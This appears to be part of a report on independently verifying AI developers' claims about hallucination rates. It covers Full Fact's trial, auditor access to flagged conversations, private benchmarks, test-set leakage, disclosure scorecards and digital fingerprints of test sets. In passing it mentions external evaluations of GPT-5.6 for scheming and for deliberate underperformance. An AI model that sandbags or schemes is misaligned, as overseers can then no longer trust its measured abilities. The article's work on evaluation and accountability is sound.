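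OpenAI and Google both objected to the trial. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. The objection about links is serious, because a model that can't open a link can only guess what it shows. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

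The objection about the developer interface is harder to address. People mostly use chatbots through apps, but Full Fact couldn't compare model versions there because it couldn't tell which version an app was running. OpenAI's own tests have a similar limitation, since it runs its models in a research environment or through the developer interface. Developers could solve this by letting outside testers select the exact version and settings that ChatGPT or Gemini users get.

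### Who could verify a private test

Nobody outside OpenAI can currently rerun its flagged-error test, though OpenAI does let outsiders test its models in other ways. OpenAI writes in its account of external testing that it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4. Its examples for GPT-5 include tests of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, but not factual accuracy. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested alignment and safeguards, and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested whether the model deliberately underperforms. In the card's section on hallucinations, OpenAI reports only its own results.

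It makes sense for scarce outside testers to test the most dangerous capabilities first. But factual errors affect far more people every day, and developers advertise their models as making fewer of them, so some outside checking of these claims would be worthwhile.

Outsiders can check whether published figures have changed by comparing saved copies of a page, but this doesn't show which figure is right. Fortune discovered the revised hallucination rates in the GPT-6 Astra announcement this way, using copies saved by the Internet Archive.

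The most thorough option is to let an outside auditor work with the conversations on the developer's computers. The auditor could draw a random sample, run both models and grade the answers independently. If the old model made errors in 40% of 400 sampled conversations and the new one in 25%, the measured reduction would be 37.5%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 49%. That would be enough to confirm that a large announced reduction was real, but not to distinguish a 37% reduction from a 30% one.

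An auditor with this access could also learn things that rerunning the test can't reveal, such as how many of the flagged answers came from the comparison model, whether any of the conversations entered the training data, and how many candidate models the developer tried before choosing one.

The strongest objection to letting an outside auditor read the conversations is privacy, since users who reported a mistake did not necessarily agree to this. Keeping the text on the developer's computers reduces the risk of a leak. The auditor could also work only with conversations from users who consent, though those may differ from the rest.

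Cost is less of an obstacle for a large developer. If each of the 800 answers contained 20 claims, having people check them all would cost $120,000 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid. Having a model do most of the grading while people check a sample would cost much less. The greater risk is that an auditor who depends on the developer for access and payment will hesitate to publish a bad result, so the contract should settle the right to publish before the auditor sees any results.

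Some companies already let an outsider run their private tests. Harvey, a legal AI company, lets Artificial Analysis test other companies' models on 120 private tasks covering 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work. Since the latest version, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

This arrangement separates the company that owns the questions from the one that publishes the scores. It would be harder with flagged conversations, because they contain real people's questions about their health, money and families. A developer could have writers replace each conversation with an invented one that tests the same fact, but the invented conversations would lose some of the messiness that makes real ones useful.

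An independent organisation could also build its own held-out test set by asking volunteers to submit conversations in which any company's chatbot got a fact wrong. Volunteers can consent to this use, and collecting flagged errors from many models would reduce the bias against any one of them. The organisation could then compare Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same conversations, which the companies' private tests don't allow.

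The main problem is leakage. To test a company's model, the organisation normally has to send the questions to that company's computers, where the company could keep and train on them. The organisation would need a contract that forbids this, and a supply of new questions in case the old ones leak anyway.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can help detect leakage. Artificial Analysis has published part of AA-Omniscience and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, it found that index scores on the two parts were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If models had memorised the published questions, their scores on those questions should have been higher. The comparison can't rule out that companies had saved the private questions too, because a model that had learned both parts would do equally well on both.

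Collecting enough conversations would also take time. Volunteers who submit errors are probably even less typical than users who press a button, and the organisation would have to confirm every error itself. Full Fact, which complains that no independent public-interest body systematically checks chatbots' accuracy, is developing its own benchmark.

A disclosure standard is the easiest remedy because it requires no access to private conversations. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores what the company discloses about its models, is an example to follow. OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquired the data used to build o3 and o4-mini. It had written only that the data included public information, material from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The GPT-5.6 card describes the training data in nearly the same words.

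A similar scorecard for private tests could have separate marks for the number of conversations, the share from each older model, the search setting and the rules for keeping the test out of training. Developers might object that details about the grader would help others or their own staff game the test. They could give those details to an auditor and publish the rest.

A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its test set on the day it freezes the set. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. The code reveals nothing useful about the conversations. An auditor who later gained access to the test set could recalculate the code and confirm that the developer had not removed conversations that made the new model look bad. The auditor would still have to examine how the developer chose the conversations,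 because a matching code doesn't show that the original selection was fair.
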